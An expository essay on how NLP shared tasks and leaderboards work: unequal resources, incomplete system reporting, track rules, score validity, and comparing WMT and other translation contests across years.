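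Parra Escartín and colleagues received 175 responses to their 2017 survey and analysed the 167 from people who knew what a shared task was. Of these respondents, 81% agreed that groups with more staff and computing power have an unfair advantage. They were more divided on whether organisers should enter their own tasks, with 60% leaning towards yes. The survey spread through mailing lists and social media, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The rank figures are better evidence of which teams win than these opinions are.

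### What teams leave out

Outsiders could account for some of these differences if teams described their systems fully, but teams often leave out important details. *Beyond Free-Form Generation* examined 517 Kaggle solutions and found that 234 did not make clear whether or how the team had adapted its model, for example by full fine-tuning. The form of the output was unknown for 73, and the type of model for 46. The study had already excluded reports that were very short or gave fewer than two kinds of detail about the method, so ordinary write-ups are probably less complete. System papers for shared tasks are more formal than Kaggle posts and may be more complete.

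In the 2017 survey, 70% of respondents said they tended to report positive results over negative ones, and 64% had noticed results that others could not replicate. Some blamed page limits, which can be as low as four pages, and others said that industry and government teams tended to reveal less. However, Nissim and colleagues found that company teams were more likely than others to publish a paper, though a paper can still be vague.

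About 9% of the teams in Nissim and colleagues' sample published no paper. At WMT25, 43 teams registered, seven withdrew or were disqualified, and three of the rest gave no information about their systems. Three of the 13 HalluScoring teams did not submit a paper either. One of them, IslamicAI, came second in the general-knowledge subtask, so outsiders do not know what system earned that rank.

To keep teams from withdrawing for fear of a low rank, Parra Escartín and colleagues suggested in their 2017 paper on ethics that organizers rank only the upper half of the systems or leave the lower half unnamed. The E2E challenge used a version of this, letting teams in the lower half withdraw or hide their names. Other researchers may then not learn who tried which failing method, unless the team still describes its system. Fear of a low rank may also not be why teams withdraw. Only five survey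 respondents had pulled out of a contest, and they gave practical reasons, such as poor documentation, too much work or a system that wasn't ready. Five people are too few to settle the matter, and those who left out of embarrassment may not have said so.

The checklist that Parra Escartín and colleagues drew up from the survey covers both problems. It asks organisers to state, among other things:

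- whether organisers, annotators and evaluators may enter
- whether teams may use their own data
- whether teams must publish a system paper, their code and a detailed list of their data
- whether low-ranked teams may remain anonymous
- which metrics will decide the ranking

It has no item on computing power or staff time, although one suggestion in the survey comments was that system papers should report both. A list of data and code would show that team A used a newer model than team B, but not that A tried 200 versions of its system and B only three.

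The 2026 study proposes a different standard, one that concerns the system itself. Teams would separately report the exact model they started from, any changes to its parameters, any intermediate generation or retrieval, the form of the final output, and the post-processing. They would also describe their data and how they searched for the best version. WMT moved in this direction for 2026 by accepting only systems whose teams had filled in a questionnaire about the model and by requiring a paper from every team.

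### What rules can make equal

Organisers can also limit the differences in advance. The traditional method is a closed track, in which teams may train only on data the organisers supply, alongside an open track without that limit. Nissim and colleagues saw closed tracks becoming rarer, because almost every good system relied on components trained on outside data. Banning those components would exclude the best methods, and prescribing a fixed set would burden everyone. Recent contests limit other things instead.

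| Contest | What the rules fix | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| WMT general translation, constrained track | Open weights and a 20-billion-parameter limit | Base model, training data, computing power, number of drafts per text |
| HalluScoring 2026 | A 13-billion-parameter limit and no retrieval while the system runs | Base model, training data, ensembling |
| WMT26 model compression, constrained track | Base model and hardware | Further training, the software that runs the model, staff time |

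The WMT track is meant to let entries of a similar class compete and let other groups build on them. The rules count every parameter in an ensemble or a mixture-of-experts model, even though the latter uses only some of its parameters for each word. But a team may still train its small model on the outputs of a much larger one, as in WMT's instruction task. The WMT25 findings are unclear about training data. They list open licensing as a condition but later say that the organisers restricted training data in neither track. The 2026 rules allow any data that lets the team release its model.

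The size limit therefore does more to equalise the resources needed to run a system than those needed to build it. Shy-hunyuan-MT was about a third of the permitted size, but its base model came from Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. The open-weights rule may help smaller groups more, because anyone can run a released system on new texts or add it to a controlled comparison. Companies that will not release a model have to enter the unconstrained track.

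HalluScoring's ban on retrieval has a similar limit. It was meant to make scores reflect the model itself rather than information it retrieved. The team Hashtag AI obeyed the rule but used a retrieval system beforehand to find difficult facts, from which it built training examples. The method is reasonable, but it means that teams can still use retrieval to prepare training data. The organisers allowed outside training data and asked only that teams disclose it. They also required a generative language model, yet REGLAT won a subtask with three encoders, which classify text rather than generate it. Two teams built their detectors on Fanar, which had also generated the answers in one of the contest's datasets. This overlap could have helped or hurt them.

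### Fixing the base model

WMT's model compression task, in which teams try to make a language model smaller and faster without making its translations worse, comes closest to a controlled comparison. Every constrained entry must derive from Gemma 3 12B (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026, *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*). Teams submit working software, which the organisers run on the same type of Nvidia processor. Ten teams entered this track. The published quality scores come from automatic metrics that don't use reference translations, so they carry the usual risk of favouring systems that don't translate better.

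Two entries from the Tiny Titans team make a clear comparison because they used the same base model and hardware. The original model takes up 22.7 gibibytes and scored 56.3 on CometKiwi for Czech-to-German translation. One entry stored most of the model's numbers in four bits each, which cut its size to 7.1 gibibytes and left the score at 56.3. The other replaced large tables of numbers with products of smaller ones and then retrained the model. It took up 11.8 gibibytes and scored 31.5. The difference between the two entries must therefore come from the method.

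The task also had an unconstrained track, where teams could compress any model under 20 billion parameters. One team, Pare4Bit, entered both tracks with four-bit models, which gives a nearly direct measurement of b, the gain from a newer base model:

| Translation direction | Gemma 3 12B in four bits | Gemma 4 12B in four bits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to German | 56.8 | 58.7 | 1.9 |
| English to Chinese | 76.4 | 79.1 | 2.6 |
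| English to Egyptian Arabic | 60.1 | 68.2 | 8.1 |

The comparison is imperfect because the Gemma 4 version had gone through training designed for four-bit storage and took up more space (9.6 gibibytes against 7.1). Still, the gain for Egyptian Arabic is about four times the spread among the constrained entries that only reduced Gemma 3's numerical precision. A ranking that mixed the two tracks would have hidden that a team could have raised its score more by choosing a newer model than by finding the best way to compress the old one.

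Even here, teams run their models on different software. In one speed test, the organisers' own eight-bit baseline needed 12,234 seconds for a job that the fastest system finished in 83, and Gowda and colleagues attribute the whole gap to the software. Microsoft's team wrote its own engine and offered the best combination of speed and quality, so its speed reflects engineering as well as compression. A small setting can also affect results. One student team's program stopped each translation after 150 tokens (words or parts of words), which cut off long paragraphs and lowered its quality score.

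Results from a fixed base model may not apply to the next one, and Gemma 4 was already available. The organisers also had to install and run every entry. Two organisers work for Microsoft and two for the Italian research institute FBK, and teams from both institutions entered. Running all the software in one environment, with a published evaluation program, leaves less room for an insider's advantage than relying on teams' own reports would.

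### One prompt for every model

Organisers' baselines can show what a team added, as with GemTrans, but only if they are run well. For WMT25, the organisers gave 20 language models the same generic instruction and asked them to translate whole documents at once. If a model lost the paragraph breaks, they had it translate one paragraph at a time. GPT-4.1 translated 97% of documents whole, compared with 68% for Claude 4 and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. Kocmi and colleagues warn that this set-up may have handicapped models such as TowerLLM and EuroLLM, whose developers had tuned them for particular translation instructions. A low rank for one of these models could therefore be due to poor translation ability or an unsuitable prompt.

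Systems given the same prompt also used different amounts of computation. The organisers left Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning mode on, so it worked through each text before translating it, but switched off Qwen3-235B's to avoid errors in collecting the output. Gemini produced 16.4 million tokens and cost about $251, while GPT-4.1 produced 3.5 million and cost about $32. Gemini's first places are useful to anyone choosing a translation system, but they are weaker evidence that Google trained a better model, since some of the lead may come from the extra reasoning.

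Organisers could run each specialised model a second time with the prompt its developers recommend. The organisers estimate that collecting the main test translations from 14 of the models cost about $411 in total, so the extra computing would be cheap. Most of the expense would come from having people rate the additional translations.

### Fairness and knowledge

Parra Escartín and colleagues treated unequal resources as an ethical problem. Teams use good results to impress funders, so a contest that favours rich teams can make them richer. They wanted organisers to set the conditions for training and testing beforehand. Nissim and colleagues replied within the year that advancing research should come before fair competition, and that inequality is "partly unsolvable and intrinsic to life". They argued that teams should use the best resources they can get, because restrictions slow progress.

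They proposed making the main contest a public track. Teams could use any data, code and models if they shared them all afterwards, and a secondary track would be open to teams that could not share. The contest would still be unequal, but everyone could start the next one with the winners' resources. They would also let organisers compete if the organisers disclosed it in both the overview and the system paper.

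The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about whether the competition is fair and the other about whose method is better. Two equally rich companies can compete fairly with different base models, and the ranking still won't show whose method is better. Nissim and colleagues are right that closed tracks never solved this, because they restrict data but not models or computing power. But their claim that inequality need not harm research depends on somebody running the missing comparisons later. Shared code and weights make that possible, but someone still needs the time and computing power to do it. Fairness matters more when a place in the ranking brings money. Survey respondents disagreed about how often it does, and many thought that a good result helps with funding but is not crucial.

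WMT has since adopted part of the sharing proposal. Its constrained teams must release their models, and for 2026 the organisers recommended that newcomers build on the previous year's constrained systems. They also published a tutorial on fine-tuning Hunyuan, the best of those systems. Teams that fine-tune it start from the same base model, so a difference between their scores better reflects what each team did.

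## When a better score means progress

Teams that fine-tune the previous year's best open system start where the last contest ended, so each campaign can build on the one before. People outside the contest usually look for such progress in the scores. Suppose the restaurant contest runs for a second year, and the winner scores 88 where the previous winner scored 84. Someone who concludes that computers now describe restaurants better has accepted four claims:

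1. The score reflects the quality that readers care about.
2. The test texts stand for the texts that people need in practice.
3. The two years' scores use the same scale.
4. The gain comes from an idea that other people can reuse.

Organisers can rank their entries whether or not any of these claims is true, so a tidy leaderboard is no evidence for them.

### Whether the score reflects quality

Construct validity is how well a score reflects the quality people take it to measure. Automatic metrics lacked it at WMT25 when their top-ranked system was not the one annotators ranked first. Human ratings can lack it too, because the written protocol determines which qualities raters look for.

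WMT25's annotators mostly looked for errors. The researcher who re-rated 40 Serbian documents to check the effect of the alphabet also marked exceptionally well-translated passages, whose natural phrasing departed from the English but kept its meaning. GemTrans, which had finished eighth in the official ranking, had the largest share of words in such passages, at 5.7%, compared with 4.2% for the human translation, 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.0% for GPT-4.1. GemTrans made slightly more errors than GPT-4.1, but it scored higher (96.1 to 92.6) when the researcher added the share of well-translated words and subtracted the share of faulty ones. These are only one person's judgments, but they cover a quality that the official score could not record.

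The same omission may explain why literature scored higher than any other domain. From English to Japanese, the best system scored 98.4 on the amateur story and 86.3 on speech. Kocmi and colleagues offer two explanations. The organisers had not selected the literary texts for difficulty, and annotators who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that is correct but loses the author's voice.

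Organisers can reply that it is sensible to measure freedom from errors. The reader of a medicine leaflet wants that, and marked errors are easier to check than an impression of style. The reply holds if the organisers describe the result as freedom from errors, but not if they call it translation quality and a publisher uses it to choose a system for novels.

Averaging the scores can also hide what users care about. In *I dont like leaderboards*, Reiter objects that almost all leaderboards report average performance, although many users also need a guaranteed minimum, especially where safety is at stake. Suppose one system scores 90 on every restaurant description. Another scores 95 on 98% of them and zero on the rest, because it describes dishes as safe for customers with allergies when they aren't. The second system wins with an average of 93.1, although its errors make it too dangerous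 for a restaurant to use.

The Last Translation Benchmark, which Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built from 3,456 difficult inputs in 109 languages, replaces the general score with specific checks. It includes the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses. Under the contributor's rule for this sentence, the word must not imply that the nurses are women, and a language model checks whether a translation follows the rule. A system's score is the percentage of inputs on which it passes every rule.

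A score of 60% on this benchmark has a plain meaning, unlike a rating of 60 out of 100. Each rule also specifies what the checker should look for, so a model can catch mistakes it would have made itself. But the rules cover only the failures that contributors expected, so a translation can pass them all and still be poor in other ways.

### Whether the test texts stand for the task

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other data, users and settings. Reiter gives examples of data sets that undermine it. WeatherGov, which many researchers used to test forecast generators, contained the output of a rule-based program instead of forecasts written by people, so the systems with the best scores were the best at imitating an existing program. He also objects that the two most common data sets for news summarisation, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, contain no real news summaries.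 XSum uses the introductory sentence of each article as the summary, and that sentence may mention things that the rest of the article doesn't.

Reiter criticizes papers that report scores on public test data outside a shared task. He exempts well-run shared tasks from his charge of poor science because participants do not see the test data and someone else does the scoring. But his objections to the data and the measures also apply to shared tasks, because hiding unsuitable texts does not make them suitable.

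Even good test data usually comes from the same source as the training data, which makes the test easier than real use. Mille, Dhole and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets*, built 80 extra test sets for GEM to measure this effect. Some were subsets of the original test set, such as inputs about topics missing from the training data. Others contained inputs altered with typing errors, changed numbers or reordered facts. A third group contained new material, including news articles about COVID-19 for summarisation systems whose training articles predated the pandemic. Four versions of a model that did well on the ordinary test sets did worse on new topics, and small input changes that would not trouble a person disrupted their output.

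No contest can test every kind of text, and organisers can fairly say that nobody should expect it to. A result for news articles is useful to people who translate news. The additional test sets let organisers check how well that result holds for other kinds of text without replacing the main test.

WMT uses test suites, collections of texts that outside researchers write to examine one particular weakness. According to WMT (2026), researchers send in their source texts, the organisers mix them with the main test material, and the teams translate everything. The organisers then return the translations to the researchers, who evaluate them in their own way. The aim is to find serious faults that are "hidden in the average" when most of the output is good. For 2026, researchers could attach their own prompt to each text and use language models to write or grade the material.

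The six suites of 2025 contained 72,449 passages, far more than the main test. Three of them covered English to Russian:

- DFKI, a German research centre, wrote 465 items on 55 linguistic difficulties, similar to exercises for student translators.
- A gender suite used 1,000 Amazon product reviews in the first person. English usually does not reveal whether a reviewer is a man or a woman, but Russian often forces the translator to choose.
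- A suite of Reddit posts tested misspellings, abbreviations and expressive spellings.

The table gives some systems' ranks in each. Systems can share a rank.

| System | Main test, human ratings | Reddit posts | Gender balance | Linguistic difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Wenyiil | 3 | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| Algharb | 5 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
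| Cohere's entry | 6 | 6 | 34 | 9 |
| Yandex | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A company that handles customer messages might choose Wenyiil over Yandex if it read only the main ranking, even though Yandex did much better on the Reddit posts. However, the Reddit suite used CometKiwi, one of the metrics that had overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT in the main task. The suite's creators found that CometKiwi sometimes rewarded a system for copying a spelling such as "mooooorreeee" without translating it. Averages can also mislead, as in the gender suite, where seven systems in each of its two languages, Russian and Serbian, had nearly balanced scores overall but favoured men for some kinds of product and women for others.

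### Better for whom

Even if a score is valid and its test texts are well chosen, the system with the highest score may be the wrong one for most users. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) argue this in *Utility is in the Eye of the User* using the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a product. They compare a user's utility with that of an imaginary consumer who cares only about a system's rank.

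On a leaderboard with systems at 78%, 81% and 92%, a team that improves a new system from 82% to 91% stays in second place. Users still gain a great deal, because the system now makes half as many errors. Another two points would put it in first place, which matters a lot to the team but very little to users. Leaderboards therefore give teams little reason to build a small system that is good but not the best, although many people would prefer one.

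The WMT25 ranking also took no account of cost, although the organisers published it. Translations from Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about 38 times as much to collect as those from DeepSeek V3, and Gemini led by 3.9 points out of 100 from Czech to Ukrainian. A news site that wants to translate all its readers' comments might reasonably choose DeepSeek. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky complain that most rankings also omit fairness and reliability on unusual inputs, both of which users value.

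They admit that researchers build efficient models without encouragement from leaderboards. DistilBERT, for example, was 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT, the model it imitated, and kept 97% of its language understanding. They argue only that researchers would build more such models if leaderboards rewarded them. That is plausible, but nobody can observe the field without its leaderboards. Since their paper appeared, WMT has set size limits for its constrained track and added a contest on compression, so small systems now have their own rankings.

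Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose requiring every entry to report its size, speed and energy use, and letting users set their own weights to create personal leaderboards. Choosing weights is difficult because few people know how many points of quality they would give up for a faster reply. The two researchers suggest asking users how much they would pay to cut the waiting time from 200 to 100 milliseconds.

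GEM's founders decided not to have a single ranking because they wanted to avoid encouraging "hill climbing on a leaderboard" (Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues, 2021, *The GEM Benchmark*), an objection they credit to the linguist Tal Linzen. Hill climbing means making whatever small changes raise the score, which need not teach anyone why a system works or when it fails. GEM began with 11 data sets in 18 languages and reported many measures for each. Its organisers also planned to score the test submissions with measures they had not announced. They collected ratings with software from GENIE, a project that aimed to turn human evaluation into a leaderboard score, but designed their own evaluation.

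In GEM's first results on the E2E restaurant data, T5 came last of four systems on six measures, including BLEU and ROUGE, but second on BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings. A single score would have hidden this difference. But a table with seven scores has no obvious winner, and each team can advertise the measure on which it did best. Gehrmann and colleagues' approach therefore depends on readers studying the table, and a buyer in a hurry will probably look for a ranking elsewhere.

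### Setting one year against the next

WMT scores from different years are not directly comparable, although one of WMT's stated goals is to produce scores that future research can use for comparison. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues explain that annotators in separate campaigns use the scale differently, so organisers who want to compare an old system with a new one have to rate both again in the same campaign. The texts also change every year, and in 2025 the organisers deliberately made them harder.

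The organizers found difficult documents with a program that reads only the source text and predicts how well systems will translate it. They averaged the predictions for each document's paragraphs, kept the documents with the worst averages and removed garbled ones by hand. For speech, they took a short clip from each of about 2,700 videos per language and discarded 90% of the clips in this filtering, so the speech test represents roughly the hardest tenth of the material. A system that scored 90 on ordinary clips one year and 80 on these clips the next might not have changed.

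The organisers had a good reason to choose harder texts, since strong systems get nearly the same marks on easy ones and are then hard to rank. But if organisers keep making the test harder to separate the best systems as they improve, new scores are no longer comparable with old ones. They cannot get both a clear ranking and comparable scores from one test and one set of systems.

Organizers can measure progress by entering an old system in the new contest. Suppose last year's winner scored 90 and this year's scored 88 on harder texts. If last year's winner scores 82 on the new texts, the field has gained six points, although the winning score fell by two. Published annotation times suggest that rating an extra system would take fairly little work. At WMT25, rating one system took between about 2.5 hours (English to Ukrainian) and 12 hours (English to Italian). The old system has to be available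 in its original form, but a company may have altered or withdrawn a commercial one. This is a further reason to require teams to release their models.

Any one of several changes to the 2026 contest, besides its new texts, would make it unsafe to subtract a 2025 score from a 2026 score. WMT (2026) kept 11 of the 16 translation directions that people had judged in 2025 and added 12 others, including English to Kazakh and to Northern Sámi. Each text came with instructions, such as to use a formal style or a given glossary, and annotators were to count a failure to follow them as a translation error, so a system could lose points for something that earlier contests had not tested. Annotators also saw several translations side by side.

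The WebNLG challenges allow a few more comparisons. In 2017, teams turned triples into English, and part of the test covered topics missing from the training data, such as athletes and politicians. In 2020, the organisers moved those topics into the training data, made films, musical works and scientists the new unseen topics, and added Russian. The 2023 contest kept Russian and added four languages with much less training data: Breton, Irish, Maltese and Welsh.

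A 2017 score for unfamiliar topics can hardly be compared with a 2020 score, because the topics, inputs and references all differ. Researchers can still compare how much systems lost when the topic was new, which both of the first two contests measured. The 2020 organisers also scored FORGe, a system from the 2017 contest, alongside an updated version. Any entry that beat the 2017 version did so on the same inputs and under the same measures, which is direct evidence of improvement. No system links the 2020 results for English with the 2023 results for Maltese in this way. The 2023 contest extended the task to more languages, which is a kind of progress that the scores don't measure.

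Mille and colleagues suggest keeping the old test set and adding new ones beside it. Earlier results then stay comparable, and the new sets reveal what the old one missed. But systems have had years to absorb the old set, as GEM found when it reused WebNLG's 2020 test in 2024. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues keep adding examples to the Last Translation Benchmark and publish it in numbered versions, so that people can at least compare scores on the same version. But its contributors look for inputs that current leading models fail on, so those models score low by design. A later model may look like a great advance partly because nobody chose the examples to make it fail.

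### Human translations as a fixed point

If scales and texts change every year, organisers might use a professional human translation as the fixed point and report how far the best system is from the human level. This is difficult because, in 2025, human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them.

| Direction | Human translation | Best system | Difference |
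|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Human ahead by 9.9 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Human ahead by 4.3 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | System ahead by 4.2 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | System ahead by 6.3 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | System ahead by 12.9 |

(The text of the findings paper puts the Icelandic lead at 20 points, but its own table of scores gives the ten shown here.)

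The table shows only that annotators rated the best system above one agency's work, not that machines translate into Russian much better than people do. Different sponsors paid different agencies for each language, so the human baseline changes with the agency. Kocmi and colleagues warn that the translations were not checked as carefully as a legal document or a published book would be. The Russian ones were probably weak, and the two language-model judges also gave them the lowest average of the 13 sets they scored. Annotators may also have preferred the machines' wording.

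Human translations are still a useful check on claims that a language is solved. The Icelandic result showed plenty of room for improvement in 2025, which a ranking of machines alone would not have revealed. But the 2026 organisers planned to do without human references in many language pairs, and encouraged translators to start from machine output in the others. This saves money and may produce fewer mistakes. However, a reference that starts from machine output no longer shows what a person would write independently, so the gap between it and a system's translation means less than before.

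### Known targets and surprise tasks

Other researchers may learn little from a higher score, even when the gain is valid and the scale has not changed. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, point out that organisers of shared tasks announce the problem and its format long before the test. A team can therefore get a strong result by engineering for that one task. In the restaurant contest, for example, a team might write a program that checks for price ranges and children's menus, which would raise the team's score but be useless for weather reports.

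Cruz and Aji do not consider this a defect, because shared tasks exist to measure how well teams adapt to a specific target. They want an additional event that measures general ability, modelled on the school Olympiads in mathematics and informatics. It would run as follows:

1. Organisers publish the rules, including limits on time and length, but not the kinds of task.
2. Outside authors propose tasks, and a small committee selects some and seals them. It publishes a digital fingerprint of the sealed file, so that anyone can later check that nobody altered it.
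3. Teams hand in a finished model, or commit to a fixed version of a commercial one, before anyone reveals a task.
4. Organisers run every model with the same program and settings.
5. Afterwards they release the tasks, the program and the scores.

A team could not write a checker for restaurants, because it would not know whether the tasks would involve restaurants. It also could not test dozens of versions on the tasks and enter the best one.

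Cruz and Aji support the need for the event by citing work on GSM8k, a collection of school mathematics problems. When other researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, some models' accuracy fell by up to 13%. This is good evidence for using new questions. It is weaker evidence for keeping the type of problem a surprise, because the new problems were of a familiar type and an ordinary hidden test set would also have revealed the drop.

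Nobody has run the event yet, and Cruz and Aji list several weaknesses themselves. With only a handful of tasks, the winner may depend on which abilities the committee chose. An error in the organisers' program would affect everyone. The organisers could not tell whether a commercial model was using other tools behind its interface.

Text generation would probably be hard to include in a surprise event. Cruz and Aji prefer tasks that a program can mark, and they would keep human judging small and supplementary. Those terms would favour questions with definite answers, but judging a summary or a story still takes human readers. A surprise event could include such tasks only if it had trained raters and a protocol ready for texts that nobody had described to the raters beforehand.

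The two formats also measure different things. A hospital that wants summaries of nurses' notes needs to know how well a system can adapt to that job, so it has no reason to hide the job from the system's builders. A company choosing one model for all its staff needs to know about general ability. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other, since general models may improve while every team's additions to them become no more useful.

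### Ideas in the papers

Another, more radical defence of shared tasks is that scores were never their purpose. Donna Harman valued the first TREC because it compared more techniques than any one group would try. On this view, a contest succeeds if researchers learn which ideas work and when, even if nobody can say how much the field improved.

UniAgent gives the overview paper a central place in this process. Two teams may use different names for the same method, so the organisers put the descriptions into common terms, connect the methods to the results and look for patterns that no single team could see. In UniAgent's example, team A scores 0.75 in 15 seconds and team B scores 0.76 in 90 seconds. A leaderboard would put B first, but the sample overview calls A's approach superior because it is much faster. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky wanted leaderboards to allow this kind of judgment.

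The defence is convincing only if the papers are good enough. An overview cannot explain why a system won if the winning team did not describe its training data, and unequal resources can make a method look better than it is. The overview can still report that many teams tried a technique and how they did. Such findings also hold up better than a score when the test changes, because a method that helped on three different test sets probably does not depend on any one of them.

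UniAgent also describes a new threat to the value of pooling many attempts, which depends on teams thinking independently. AI agents now help researchers choose and test ideas, and if every team consults the same one, their submissions may become alike. Suppose 20 teams each have a 10% chance of trying a certain good idea. If they choose independently, the probability that at least one tries it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If all 20 follow the same assistant, which has a 10% chance of suggesting the idea, the probability is 10%. Real teams would fall somewhere in between, and an agent also lets each team try more ideas, which could outweigh the loss of independence.

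There is little evidence yet on which effect is larger. Teams were already converging before agents became common. At WMT25 all but one of the outside entries used generative language models, and 16 used one to correct or reason about their translations. That may only mean that the approach works, and it doesn't show that teams got the idea from an AI. UniAgent's 2027 contest will test whether agents can write good overviews, not whether they make the entries more alike. Organisers could start by asking each team which AI tools it used to develop its system and which ideas came from them. WMT already requires a questionnaire about each model, so adding these questions would take little extra effort.
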